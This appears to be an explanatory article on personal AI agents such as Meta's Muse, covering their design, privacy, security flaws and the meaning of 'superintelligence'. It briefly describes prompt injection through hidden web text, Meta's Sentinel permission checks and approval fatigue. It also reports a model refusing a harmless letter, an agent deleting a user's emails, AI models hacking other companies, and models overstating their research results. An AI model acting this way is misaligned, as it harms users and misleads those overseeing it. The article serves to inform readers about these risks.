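# Personal superintelligence as a product: AI agents for every user, the incentives behind them, and their effects on wellbeing

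## What is personal superintelligence, and who wants to build it?

Personal superintelligence is Meta's name for a highly capable AI agent that each person directs towards their own goals. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, adopted the phrase in 2025 and launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. OpenAI and Google are working on similar assistants under other names, and programmers already use open-source ones. The name describes an ambition, since researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, and Meta calls Muse only "a first step".

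Personal superintelligence is offered to users as help with everyday tasks. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), gives the example of planning a dinner party. Muse can turn a recipe video that the host saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a menu, and account for guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations, even if the host mentioned them only once. Users can also ask it to sell a car, lower a bill or adjust a training plan. Muse opens a web browser, fills in forms and negotiates. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything. Meta chose these examples for the launch.

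Muse runs on a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then to follow instructions. A chatbot passes a person's question to such a model and shows the answer. In an agent, the surrounding software also gives the model tools, such as a browser or an email account. The software carries out each step the model proposes, feeds the result back and repeats until the task is finished. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) contrasts a chatbot that helps draft an email with an agent that could in theory read a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it without help. An agent's memory is a store of notes about the user, which the software keeps between conversations and adds to the model's input when they look relevant. A personal agent combines the model, tools and memory to act for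 one user, with access to that user's accounts.

### Meta's plan, from memo to product

Meta was using the phrase by 30 June 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in a memo that he was putting all of the company's AI groups into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to pursue "personal superintelligence for everyone". *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reported that a $14.3 billion deal with the data-labelling firm Scale AI had brought in its former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer, and that the memo named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta paid for all this from an advertising business with revenue of more than $40 billion a quarter.

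A month later Zuckerberg presented the idea publicly in a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the open question was what to direct it towards. He proposed an assistant for each person that would help them reach their goals, make things, have adventures, be a better friend and become the person they aspire to be. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", and he expected smart glasses, which can take in what the wearer sees and hears, to become the main computing device. He wrote that others in the industry, whom he didn't name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole. Meta has repeated this contrast ever since. He didn't announce a product, a release date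 or a price in the letter.

Zuckerberg outlined his argument for personal superintelligence in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed on 28 July 2026 and published the full version, a 6,500-word essay, on 10 August. Meta released its AI agent, Muse, on 8 September, for adults in the United States only. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) describes it as one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company. By 22 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Levytam's *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (2026) reports the British launch on 24 November, with support for local retailers and travel services.

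Muse gained ten million accounts in six weeks, a quick start for a new kind of product. That figure counts sign-ups, not how many people still give Muse tasks, and it is one per cent or less of the "billions" Meta says it is building for.

### The promises of August 2026

Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* is the company's fullest statement of what it has in mind. Much of it concerns public policy and a theory that safety comes from spreading superintelligence widely. Its promises to individuals are more concrete than anything in the 2025 letter, and nearly all begin with the word "everyone".

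The first product is an agent that would work "24/7 on your behalf" on relationships, health, career, finances, home management and hobbies. Zuckerberg says his own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives feedback. It also plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. Everyone would also have a tutor and coach "with a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience", which would give children the extra help that only some parents can pay for today and teach adults new job skills and languages. Other tools would help people make things (his eight-year-old daughter already writes code and produces videos) or start a business without raising money or hiring a large team. People with unusual illnesses would benefit from personalised therapies and faster trials.

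Zuckerberg promises free versions "accessible to billions of people". People who want more computing power will pay through a "dynamic auction mechanism", which he says will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people bid, so a rich user's trivial request can take priority over a poor user's urgent one. Muse launched with simpler pricing, free for most of what Meta thinks people need, with subscription plans for heavier use.

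He promises a "fully private mode" in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see a user's information or give anyone else access to it, and compares it to the encryption of WhatsApp messages. Muse launched without this mode, but Meta said in September that it would add a version later in 2026 in which only the user holds the encryption key. Until then, users' privacy depends largely on Meta's promises, including that Muse does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems and that users can opt out of having their interactions train its models.

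The essay also redefines alignment. In AI research, the term usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to stay under their control. Zuckerberg writes that most laboratories have turned alignment into a defensive measure for enforcing one central set of values. As an example, he says a leading model, which he does not name, refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He writes that Meta will instead call an agent aligned when it has the same goals and values as its user, rather than Meta's own.

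The school letter suits Zuckerberg's purpose because the request was lawful, harmless and none of the developer's business. Few people would defend the refusal. Other requests are harder. A user may tell the agent to help save money and then ask it every evening to find something to buy. Two users' agents may bargain over the same car. The new definition specifies whose goals count, but not how to work out what those goals are or how to deal with the people on the other side of the transaction. Zuckerberg also keeps what he calls "important legal and safety boundaries", and he gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Some of the company's values therefore stay in the product, as they would in any product that refuses some requests.

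Reactions to the essay were mixed at best. Sherry Turkle, who founded the Initiative on Technology and Self at MIT, objected to its example of an agent helping a parent bake with a child. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, quotes her as saying that the plan would "delegate things that other people savor", and that most parents want a little more time with their children, not an AI to take over part of it. Her criticism applies more to the agent's suggestions during the baking than to its ordering of flour. Ordering flour is a chore, and handing it to an agent may well leave more time for the child, but the suggestions bring the agent into the activity that the saved time was supposed to be for. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Anthony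 Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed to at least three recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

### Other companies' versions of the aim

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the idea before Meta did. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he predicted that eventually "we can each have a personal AI team, full of virtual experts", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). The blog post *Sam Altman’s The Intelligence Age* (2024) includes more of the passage, which also describes virtual tutors who would teach children any subject, in any language and at their own pace. Zuckerberg's tutor with a PhD in every subject is a similar idea.

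By the end of that year OpenAI had a similar plan. An internal strategy paper for the first half of 2025, which became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, describes turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant". BGR's *Leaked Document Reveals ChatGPT's Plans To Build A 'Super-Assistant'* quotes the central passage, which describes an assistant that "knows you, understands what you care about" and can take on whatever a bright, reliable person could do at a computer. OpenAI's planners called its skills T-shaped, meaning that it would handle a broad range of tedious everyday tasks and have deep expertise in things most people cannot do, starting with coding. Laptop Mag (2025) gives their list of everyday tasks, which includes finding a home, contacting a lawyer, joining a gym, buying gifts, managing calendars and sending emails. The planners also saw human interaction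 as a competitor to the assistant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*.

Progress was slower than planned. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, testified in the Google case on 22 April 2025, well into the half-year in question. Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025) reports that he still described the super assistant as aspirational. OpenAI then included the aim in its plans for 2026. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo gave its product teams the task of building "the best personal super-assistant", with a personality that varies to suit each user.

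In an August 2026 interview, Altman went further and described an assistant that "watches every meeting you're in, records every call" and so has the context of a person's whole life, according to IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026). He said a version might arrive within six months. Users would choose which sources it could read, such as text messages, email or documents. It would suggest ideas and carry out tasks with their authorisation, but wouldn't make their decisions for them. In late September OpenAI released a personal agent called dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among its uses, which are closer to office work than to household tasks.

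Google unveiled its agent, Gemini Spark, in May 2026. It drafts emails, manages calendars and completes tasks, and Osmonbekov counts it, too, as a product that leans towards office work. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, has called agents of this kind a "practice run" for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans. Google's assistant is therefore partly preparation for another goal, whereas Zuckerberg presents the personal agent as the main goal.

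OpenClaw differs from all of these in who controls it. It is open source, so anyone with the skill can read its code, change it and run their own copy, and no company has to approve what it does. Meta's Muse is "modeled on" OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. When Muse came out, OpenClaw was popular with developers and programmers but had not caught on more widely, and Meta pitched Muse to everyone else, promising an agent that needs no technical experience. Even with an open-source agent, the user's control is limited, because the agent needs a language model, and if that model runs on a company's servers, the company receives whatever the agent sends.

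With Muse, dots and Gemini Spark, the user sets goals and permissions, while the company runs the model, writes the default behaviour and can change either. The companies also want much the same personal data, because they need it to give advice that fits each user. Zuckerberg's glasses and Altman's recorded calls are two ways of collecting it. For a buyer, the commercial versions differ mainly in which part of the day the assistant starts with, and less in what it is meant to become.

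### Do other labs build mainly for institutions?

Zuckerberg's essay claims a larger difference between Meta and other labs. He writes that Meta is "the company primarily focused on building personal superintelligence for everyone", while most other labs build AI for companies, governments or other institutions. He gives no figures for this claim, but relies heavily on it to argue that power will shift towards institutions if those labs lead.

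The claim describes the agents on sale in the summer of 2026 fairly accurately. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which automates presentations and multistep office tasks for white-collar staff. Companies were deploying Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork for increasingly autonomous work. *The work now within reach*, OpenAI's account of its business, focuses on what a company can do once agents make more work affordable, such as fixing a process that used to take too much specialist time or entering a market that it could not serve at a profit. One example it gives is OpenAI's research organisation, which in mid-August 2026 was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

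The claim does not accurately describe the aims of OpenAI, the most prominent of the other labs. Altman's idea of a personal AI team and the super-assistant paper both predate Meta's memo of June 2025, and the paper's list of gyms, gifts and holidays is as domestic as anything in Zuckerberg's essay. The 2025 letter's harsher claim, that others want to automate all valuable work, is even less accurate. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its title from a 2026 note in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's goals. A company's stated intentions are weak evidence about its conduct, but that applies to Meta as much as to OpenAI.

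Meta's own plans also extend beyond personal use. Zuckerberg promises superintelligence to "billions of people and small businesses". He also proposes that leading labs give the government early versions of new models during training, so that it can secure critical systems. Chan and Ortutay note that Meta also supplies its models to outside developers to build products on. Its $40 billion a quarter comes from advertisers. The remaining difference between Meta and its largest competitors is one of emphasis. In 2026 Meta offered its main agent to consumers first, while they focused first on office use.

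### How to tell whether an assistant helps

Simo wrote that ChatGPT should deliver more value than any other app, and explicitly said this did not mean taking up the most time. Value is much harder for a company to measure than time, which it can track to the second.

Time spent is one form of engagement, which is measured use of a product. Other forms include sessions, messages and return visits. Software logs engagement automatically for every user at almost no cost, which makes it a tempting proxy for value. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters, and it works as long as the two move together. Someone may return to an agent every day because it keeps solving their problems, in which case return visits track value. But they may also return out of habit or because the first answer was wrong, and the log would look the same.

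Companies use such measures in A/B tests. They randomly split users into two groups, give one the current version of the product and the other a changed version, and compare the results. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change. The method is powerful, but it detects effects only on what the company chose to record and only while the test runs. A two-week test of a chattier assistant can show whether people send more messages, but not whether they have fewer friends a year later.

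Preference training is a second way a proxy can shape an assistant. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers that score highly, often using a second model trained to predict the ratings. This is a large part of why assistants are polite, clear and willing to follow instructions. But it rewards answers that raters like when they read them, and a person can like an answer that later turns out to be bad for them.

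What ultimately matters is wellbeing, or how well a person's life goes for them. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people to rate their satisfaction with life, often on a scale from 0 to 10, to report their mood at several moments in the day, or to fill in questionnaires that count symptoms of loneliness, depression or anxiety. The answers are subjective, and the measures can give conflicting results, since a person may enjoy an evening and still think their life is going badly. But they measure wellbeing more directly than a count of messages does.

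To compare results across such different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Suppose life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on the ten-point scale, and people who give up an app for a month end it 0.2 points higher than those who keep it. The effect is 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 54 per cent of it, and a change of 0.5 SD would move them above about 69 per cent. An effect of 0.1 SD is too small for most people to notice in themselves. It is also an average, so it could come from a small change in everyone or a large change in a few people.

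## How does a personal agent work?

A personal agent takes many small steps to complete a request, most without the user's involvement. Muse is a useful example because Meta has described its parts in some detail and outsiders have since tested several of them.

### From a message to a booked flight

Users write to Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp, much as they would text a friend. In December 2026 Meta added Muse Charm. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) describes it as a keychain-sized device with a small touchscreen and a fingerprint sensor that wakes the agent.

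Suppose a user asks Muse to book a flight to a cousin's wedding. The software sends the message to the language model, Muse Spark, along with stored notes about the user and a list of tools. The model drafts a plan: find out when and where the wedding is, search for flights, pick one and pay for it. If the user has connected an email account, Muse may find the invitation there and not need to ask.

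Muse then has to reach the airline. Meta has built connectors that let Muse exchange data directly with some services. For the rest, Muse opens a web browser. The model receives the contents of a page, proposes a click or some text to type, and receives the page that results. In *Population Two Arrives*, Gosschalk describes trying this with United Airlines. Muse replied that it had no direct connection to United, offered to sign in through the browser, and booked the flight. United had not built anything for agents or agreed to let them in. Gosschalk's company sells defences against automated traffic, so he has a commercial reason to stress the lack of consent, but some businesses do object. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

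When Muse needs a password to sign in, separate software supplies it from secure storage, so the model never sees it. Muse asks the user for approval before paying. It can then pay through Link, Stripe's payment service, which issues a card number for that one purchase. The seller never receives the real card details, and a thief who copies the number can't use it again. The single-use number doesn't prevent mistakes, such as booking a flight for the wrong day. Muse also keeps an audit trail, a list of everything it has done and plans to do.

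A chatbot would suggest some flights and leave the booking to the user, who would see other times and prices while making it. With Muse, the user may see only one flight and a request to approve it. By then the agent has chosen the airline, the time of day and how many websites to compare. The audit trail can help the user reconstruct some of these choices, but only if they go back and read it.

### The model and its computer

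Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, dated 8 April 2026, presented the first version of the model, which takes in images as well as text, uses tools, and can divide a job among several agents working at once. Meta released version 1.3 six days before Muse. Alexandr Wang, the company's AI chief, said its improvements would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a stronger model, which Muse subscribers would get first.

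Each user's agent works on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. One physical server can host many virtual machines and keep them separate. The agent's machine runs in Meta's data centres, so Muse can keep working after the user closes the app or switches off the phone. It holds the user's files and login details, and the agent can write and run its own programs there. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) reports that outside observers found two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, roughly what a modest laptop has, though Meta does not guarantee those figures.

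Muse Spark doesn't run on this small machine. Whenever the agent needs the model, it sends data to Meta's larger systems and gets an answer back. Meta says that only limited data leaves the machine, for this purpose and for monitoring the product's performance. So the "dedicated computer" in Meta's advertising is a private workspace, but some of the processing involved in reading a user's email and deciding what to do about it happens on Meta's larger systems.

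None of this is unique to Meta. Reece (2026) points out in *Muse's mission* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also gives each user an 8-gigabyte machine, though few people know about it. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, product designer Mete Polat (2026) writes that all of Muse's core components had existed in other agents for over a year, and credits Meta with combining them in a form that ordinary people would use.

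### Memory and suggestions

Muse draws its notes about a user from conversations and connected accounts, and unlike a chatbot, which waits for someone to type, it can act on them unprompted. It can run scheduled jobs on its machine, such as checking an inbox every morning, and message the user when it finds something that looks important. It might spot the wedding invitation and propose flights before the user has thought about travel. That saves effort, but it also influences what the user thinks about that day.

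Some of Meta's staff found these messages unnerving. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that Muse sent a reminder to one employee's personal phone to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Signal's encryption protects a message while it travels between two phones, but not from software that has permission to read it after it arrives. Meta advertises prompts about things that matter to the user, and this reminder was close to that. An agent has to read a great deal to give such prompts, and people may not realise how much until it brings something up.

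Muse's memory can hold information about friends, relatives and contacts who never signed up, a concern Krištopaitytė (2026) raises in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*. The account holder can tell Muse to forget a fact or disconnect an app, but someone who appears only in another person's messages has no such controls.

### Permissions and the Sentinel

Users choose which apps Muse can reach and whether it can only read or also write in each. Read access to email lets Muse find the invitation, and write access lets it also send a reply. Users can also limit a permission to a single task, service or transaction, or to a limited period.

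A separate program that Meta calls the Sentinel enforces these choices. It runs on the same virtual machine as the agent and checks everything going out to the internet or a connected service. If an existing permission covers the action, the Sentinel allows it. Otherwise it blocks the action or asks the user. David Singleton, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, says requests for approval go to the user without passing through the model, so a deceived agent can't reword them.

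An agent can be deceived because its language model receives everything as text, both the user's instructions and the contents of any page it opens. Someone can hide a line on a hotel's website telling the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, and the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. Developers train models to resist it, but the training doesn't always work. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta therefore designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. The agent and its tools run in a sealed-off part of the machine, while the passwords and safety software stay outside it. Other models check Muse Spark's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. Meta also pays outsiders who find security flaws, up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user and up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws.

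This design is sensible because it doesn't depend on the model being right every time. But the Sentinel checks only whether an action is allowed, not whether it is good for the user. An overpriced flight can pass the check, so the user has to notice the price when asked to approve the booking.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests for approval tend to stop reading them. This habit, called approval fatigue, is familiar from cookie banners and software licences. It is a reasonable response when bad requests are rare. If an agent asks for permission 20 times a day and one request in 500 is a mistake, the user will see a bad request about once every 25 days, after approving some 499 good ones. Careful reading almost never makes a difference, so people skip it and approve the bad request too.

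Asking the user is nonetheless a standard industry safeguard. When OpenAI introduced its dots agents on 29 September, it similarly advised users to review consequential work. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) argues that a reviewer tires within an hour, and that designers should limit the number of requests. An agent could go ahead with anything the user can undo and list it in a summary for later. Fixed rules could cover small actions that can't be undone, leaving the user to judge only the few that are both serious and irreversible.

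Meta has taken a similar approach. Its executives told Axios that constant requests can lead people to approve them by reflex, so Muse asks for approval before more sensitive actions and proceeds with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. This probably makes the remaining requests more effective, but the user sees even fewer of the agent's choices. A time limit on permissions makes sense, because the agent may still be sending messages in December under a permission that the user granted in September and has since forgotten.

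### What Meta promises about privacy

Meta promises to keep messages between a user and Muse, and anything stored on the user's virtual machine, out of its advertising systems. The promise doesn't cover what Meta learns in other ways. For example, many online shops report purchases to Meta to measure their advertising, and they could presumably report purchases that Muse makes.

Training on users' interactions is on by default, so anyone who never finds the opt-out has in effect agreed to it.

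Meta's policies forbid its staff to look inside a user's machine, but Singleton has acknowledged that they technically could, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). The planned version with a user-held key, which Meta calls Confidential VM (for "virtual machine"), would prevent this by running the encrypted machine in protected hardware that even the operator can't access. Meta promised it for late 2026, but as of early December there were no reports that it had shipped.

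People can also become involved in a task without the user knowing. In September Meta added a feature that lets Muse phone American businesses, for instance to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. *Meta Muse is People* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Meta was testing a "human concierge", in which contractors quietly handled some of these calls. A user who asks Muse to call a clinic might reasonably expect only software and the clinic to hear the reason for the call, although using contractors doesn't break the promise about advertising.

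### Reported faults

Meta found some of the most serious problems itself. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that engineers discovered several flaws in the weeks before release. At least one could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. Teams worked nights and weekends to fix the flaws. An anonymous source at the company described "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. Koebler adds that such a rush is not necessarily unusual before a big launch, and Meta says it is proud of its security work.

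Outside researchers found more security flaws after the launch. In September, one disclosed a flaw in the Mac app that could let malicious software already on the computer take control of the agent. Meta fixed it within a day, according to Columbus's *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (2026). Later that month, after another researcher found a way into a user's virtual machine, Meta began adding a clearer safety warning to Muse, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). In late November, Fadilpašić's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (2026) described a chain of further flaws that a malicious web page could exploit.

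In October, a security firm found that strangers could easily discover the web links Muse users created to share conversations. The firm gained access to more than 6,800 of these links, which led to real users' conversations. The pages included loan applications, bank transactions and company revenue documents, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*. Meta switched the sharing feature off. The sealed machine and the Sentinel were little help because users had chosen to share the conversations and the weakness was in the links.

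New software often has flaws, and Meta fixed several of these quickly. They matter more in a personal agent because it has access to so much. A flaw in Muse may expose the user's calendar, their inbox and the ability to act on both, rather than the calendar alone, as in a calendar app.

### An agent on the user's own computer

Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people run at home. OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025, and it can browse the web, edit files and send messages without waiting for instructions between steps. FAUN.dev's *a meta ai agent posted without permission then things got worse* describes a surge in demand for Mac Minis, the small desktop computers that became the usual hardware for it. Home users can keep their files and notes on a machine they own, and no company can change the agent's default behaviour overnight.

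OpenClaw users also have to set up the protections that Meta builds into Muse, and even experts can fail at this. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, publicly described how an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from her inbox after she gave it access. Meta banned OpenClaw for internal use in February 2026. For someone without technical skills, Muse is probably safer than OpenClaw against accidents like Yue's, but its users have to trust Meta with the machine.

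## Is it right to call these products superintelligence?

These products are not superintelligence in the sense that researchers usually give the word. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 outdo the best people at some kinds of intellectual work but fail at others that skilled people can manage, and Muse's model is not among the strongest. Meta doesn't claim that Muse is superintelligence in this sense. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years", and the launch announcement calls Muse only a first step. But the word has several meanings, and Meta uses more than one.

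### Where the word comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this process an "intelligence explosion", and once it began, people would no longer set the pace of progress.

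The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the standard term with his 2014 book of that name. He defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Bostrom allowed that a machine could qualify by doing everything a human mind can do, but much faster.

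*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tries to turn such definitions into a scale that rates a system's performance separately from its generality. An "expert" system performs at least as well as 90% of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman across a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. It rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", the lowest level above "no AI".

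Campaigners and legislators have since adopted the term, which Meta uses as a slogan, for technology they want to ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not passed. The bill would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, so a product could fall under it without being superintelligent. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

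### Three meanings in Meta's own writing

Bostrom, Good, the DeepMind researchers and the campaigners all say a superintelligence must have a broad range of abilities. Zuckerberg sometimes does too, as when his essay describes a self-improving system that could command more intelligence than everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

Elsewhere in the essay, he uses the word for skill at one kind of task. He imagines a world in which only one person has a "superintelligent lawyer", and he promises adults a "superintelligent learning assistant". This is a much lower standard, which pocket calculators have met in arithmetic for half a century, though people don't call them superintelligent.

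Meta's product announcements present superintelligence as a goal the company has not yet reached. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), Meta says the model "advances our work toward personal superintelligence". Six weeks later, it called the model's successor, Muse Wonder, "a major leap" in the same direction. These claims are hard to prove wrong because almost any improvement could be described as progress towards superintelligence.

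Meta uses the word "superintelligence" for the agent on sale now, the lawyer in the thought experiment and the predicted system that surpasses everyone, so a reader can easily confuse the three.

### What the best systems can and can't do

The case for calling today's best AI superintelligent is strongest in mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Earlier that month a startup's research system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder's December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had solved between 1992 and 2025.

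AI systems also have a range that no individual can match. In September, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known test of scientific reasoning from its Intelligence Index because the leading models had largely mastered it. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index, which combines nine harder tests. One has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 68 per cent of them correctly. Another began with 70 research-level physics questions, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still solved 72 per cent of the remaining 40.

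The same models do much worse elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on a test of real programming tasks, but only 46 per cent of its changes were good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. No model led on all nine tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar split on a different index from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

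A low score doesn't prove that a model is worse than people, because a skilled person might also fail half of the tasks. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) is more informative because it compares models with something people have done. It also tests the ability to design better machines, on which Good's argument depends. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Stronger models have come out since. Epoch tried two newer ones, and neither fully solved the task even though both already knew of the human method.

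Some of the people who build these systems also think that artificial general intelligence, a lower milestone than superintelligence, has not yet been reached. In October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg, who also worked on *Levels of AGI*, put the chance of a minimal version before 2028 at about 65 per cent. Neither man says it has arrived, which is more telling because both have a commercial interest in optimism.

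The leading systems are therefore superintelligent in the task sense, at least in parts of mathematics, but not in the broad sense, because their remaining failures are too many and too important to meet the standard of "virtually all domains". This may change soon. The mathematical results came within about six months, and similar progress in AI research could quite suddenly lead to systems that meet the broad definition.

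### Which model Muse users get

Muse launched on Muse Spark, but the launch announcement didn't specify which version. Subscribers are due to get the stronger Muse Wonder first, and Meta plans to use Muse Wonder later to develop specialised models for everyone, so free users can expect to wait longest for Meta's best technology.

Muse Spark has improved quickly since April. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, described the first version as competitive but not dominant. It scored 89.5 per cent on the science test that Artificial Analysis later dropped, while Google's best model scored 94.3 per cent. Meta acknowledged that it was behind in programming and in long, multi-step agent tasks, the skill a personal agent needs most. In July, Meta compared version 1.1 with older OpenAI and Anthropic models but not with their latest, according to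 Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.

In September, Alexandr Wang told Axios that version 1.3 was "very competitive with frontier models", and an outside test supported him. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that only two Claude models scored higher on the index then in use. But the score was for the "max" setting, which lets the model reason for longest and was available only to selected Meta partners. This matters because, as Kahn recalls, Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of an earlier model, Llama 4, to raise its published scores, while the version released to the public did worse.

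Meta's position looks weaker on version 5 of the index, which has harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Muse Wonder 44 points. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 points, five more than its predecessor. The table compares Meta's models with some of the others, each at its highest effort setting.

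| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index v5, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |

Muse Wonder's score of 44 put it 18 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra and slightly behind Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The score doesn't mean that Muse Wonder is 44 per cent of the way to superintelligence, because no point on the scale represents human ability. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September on an easier version of the index, so that score can't be compared with those in the table.

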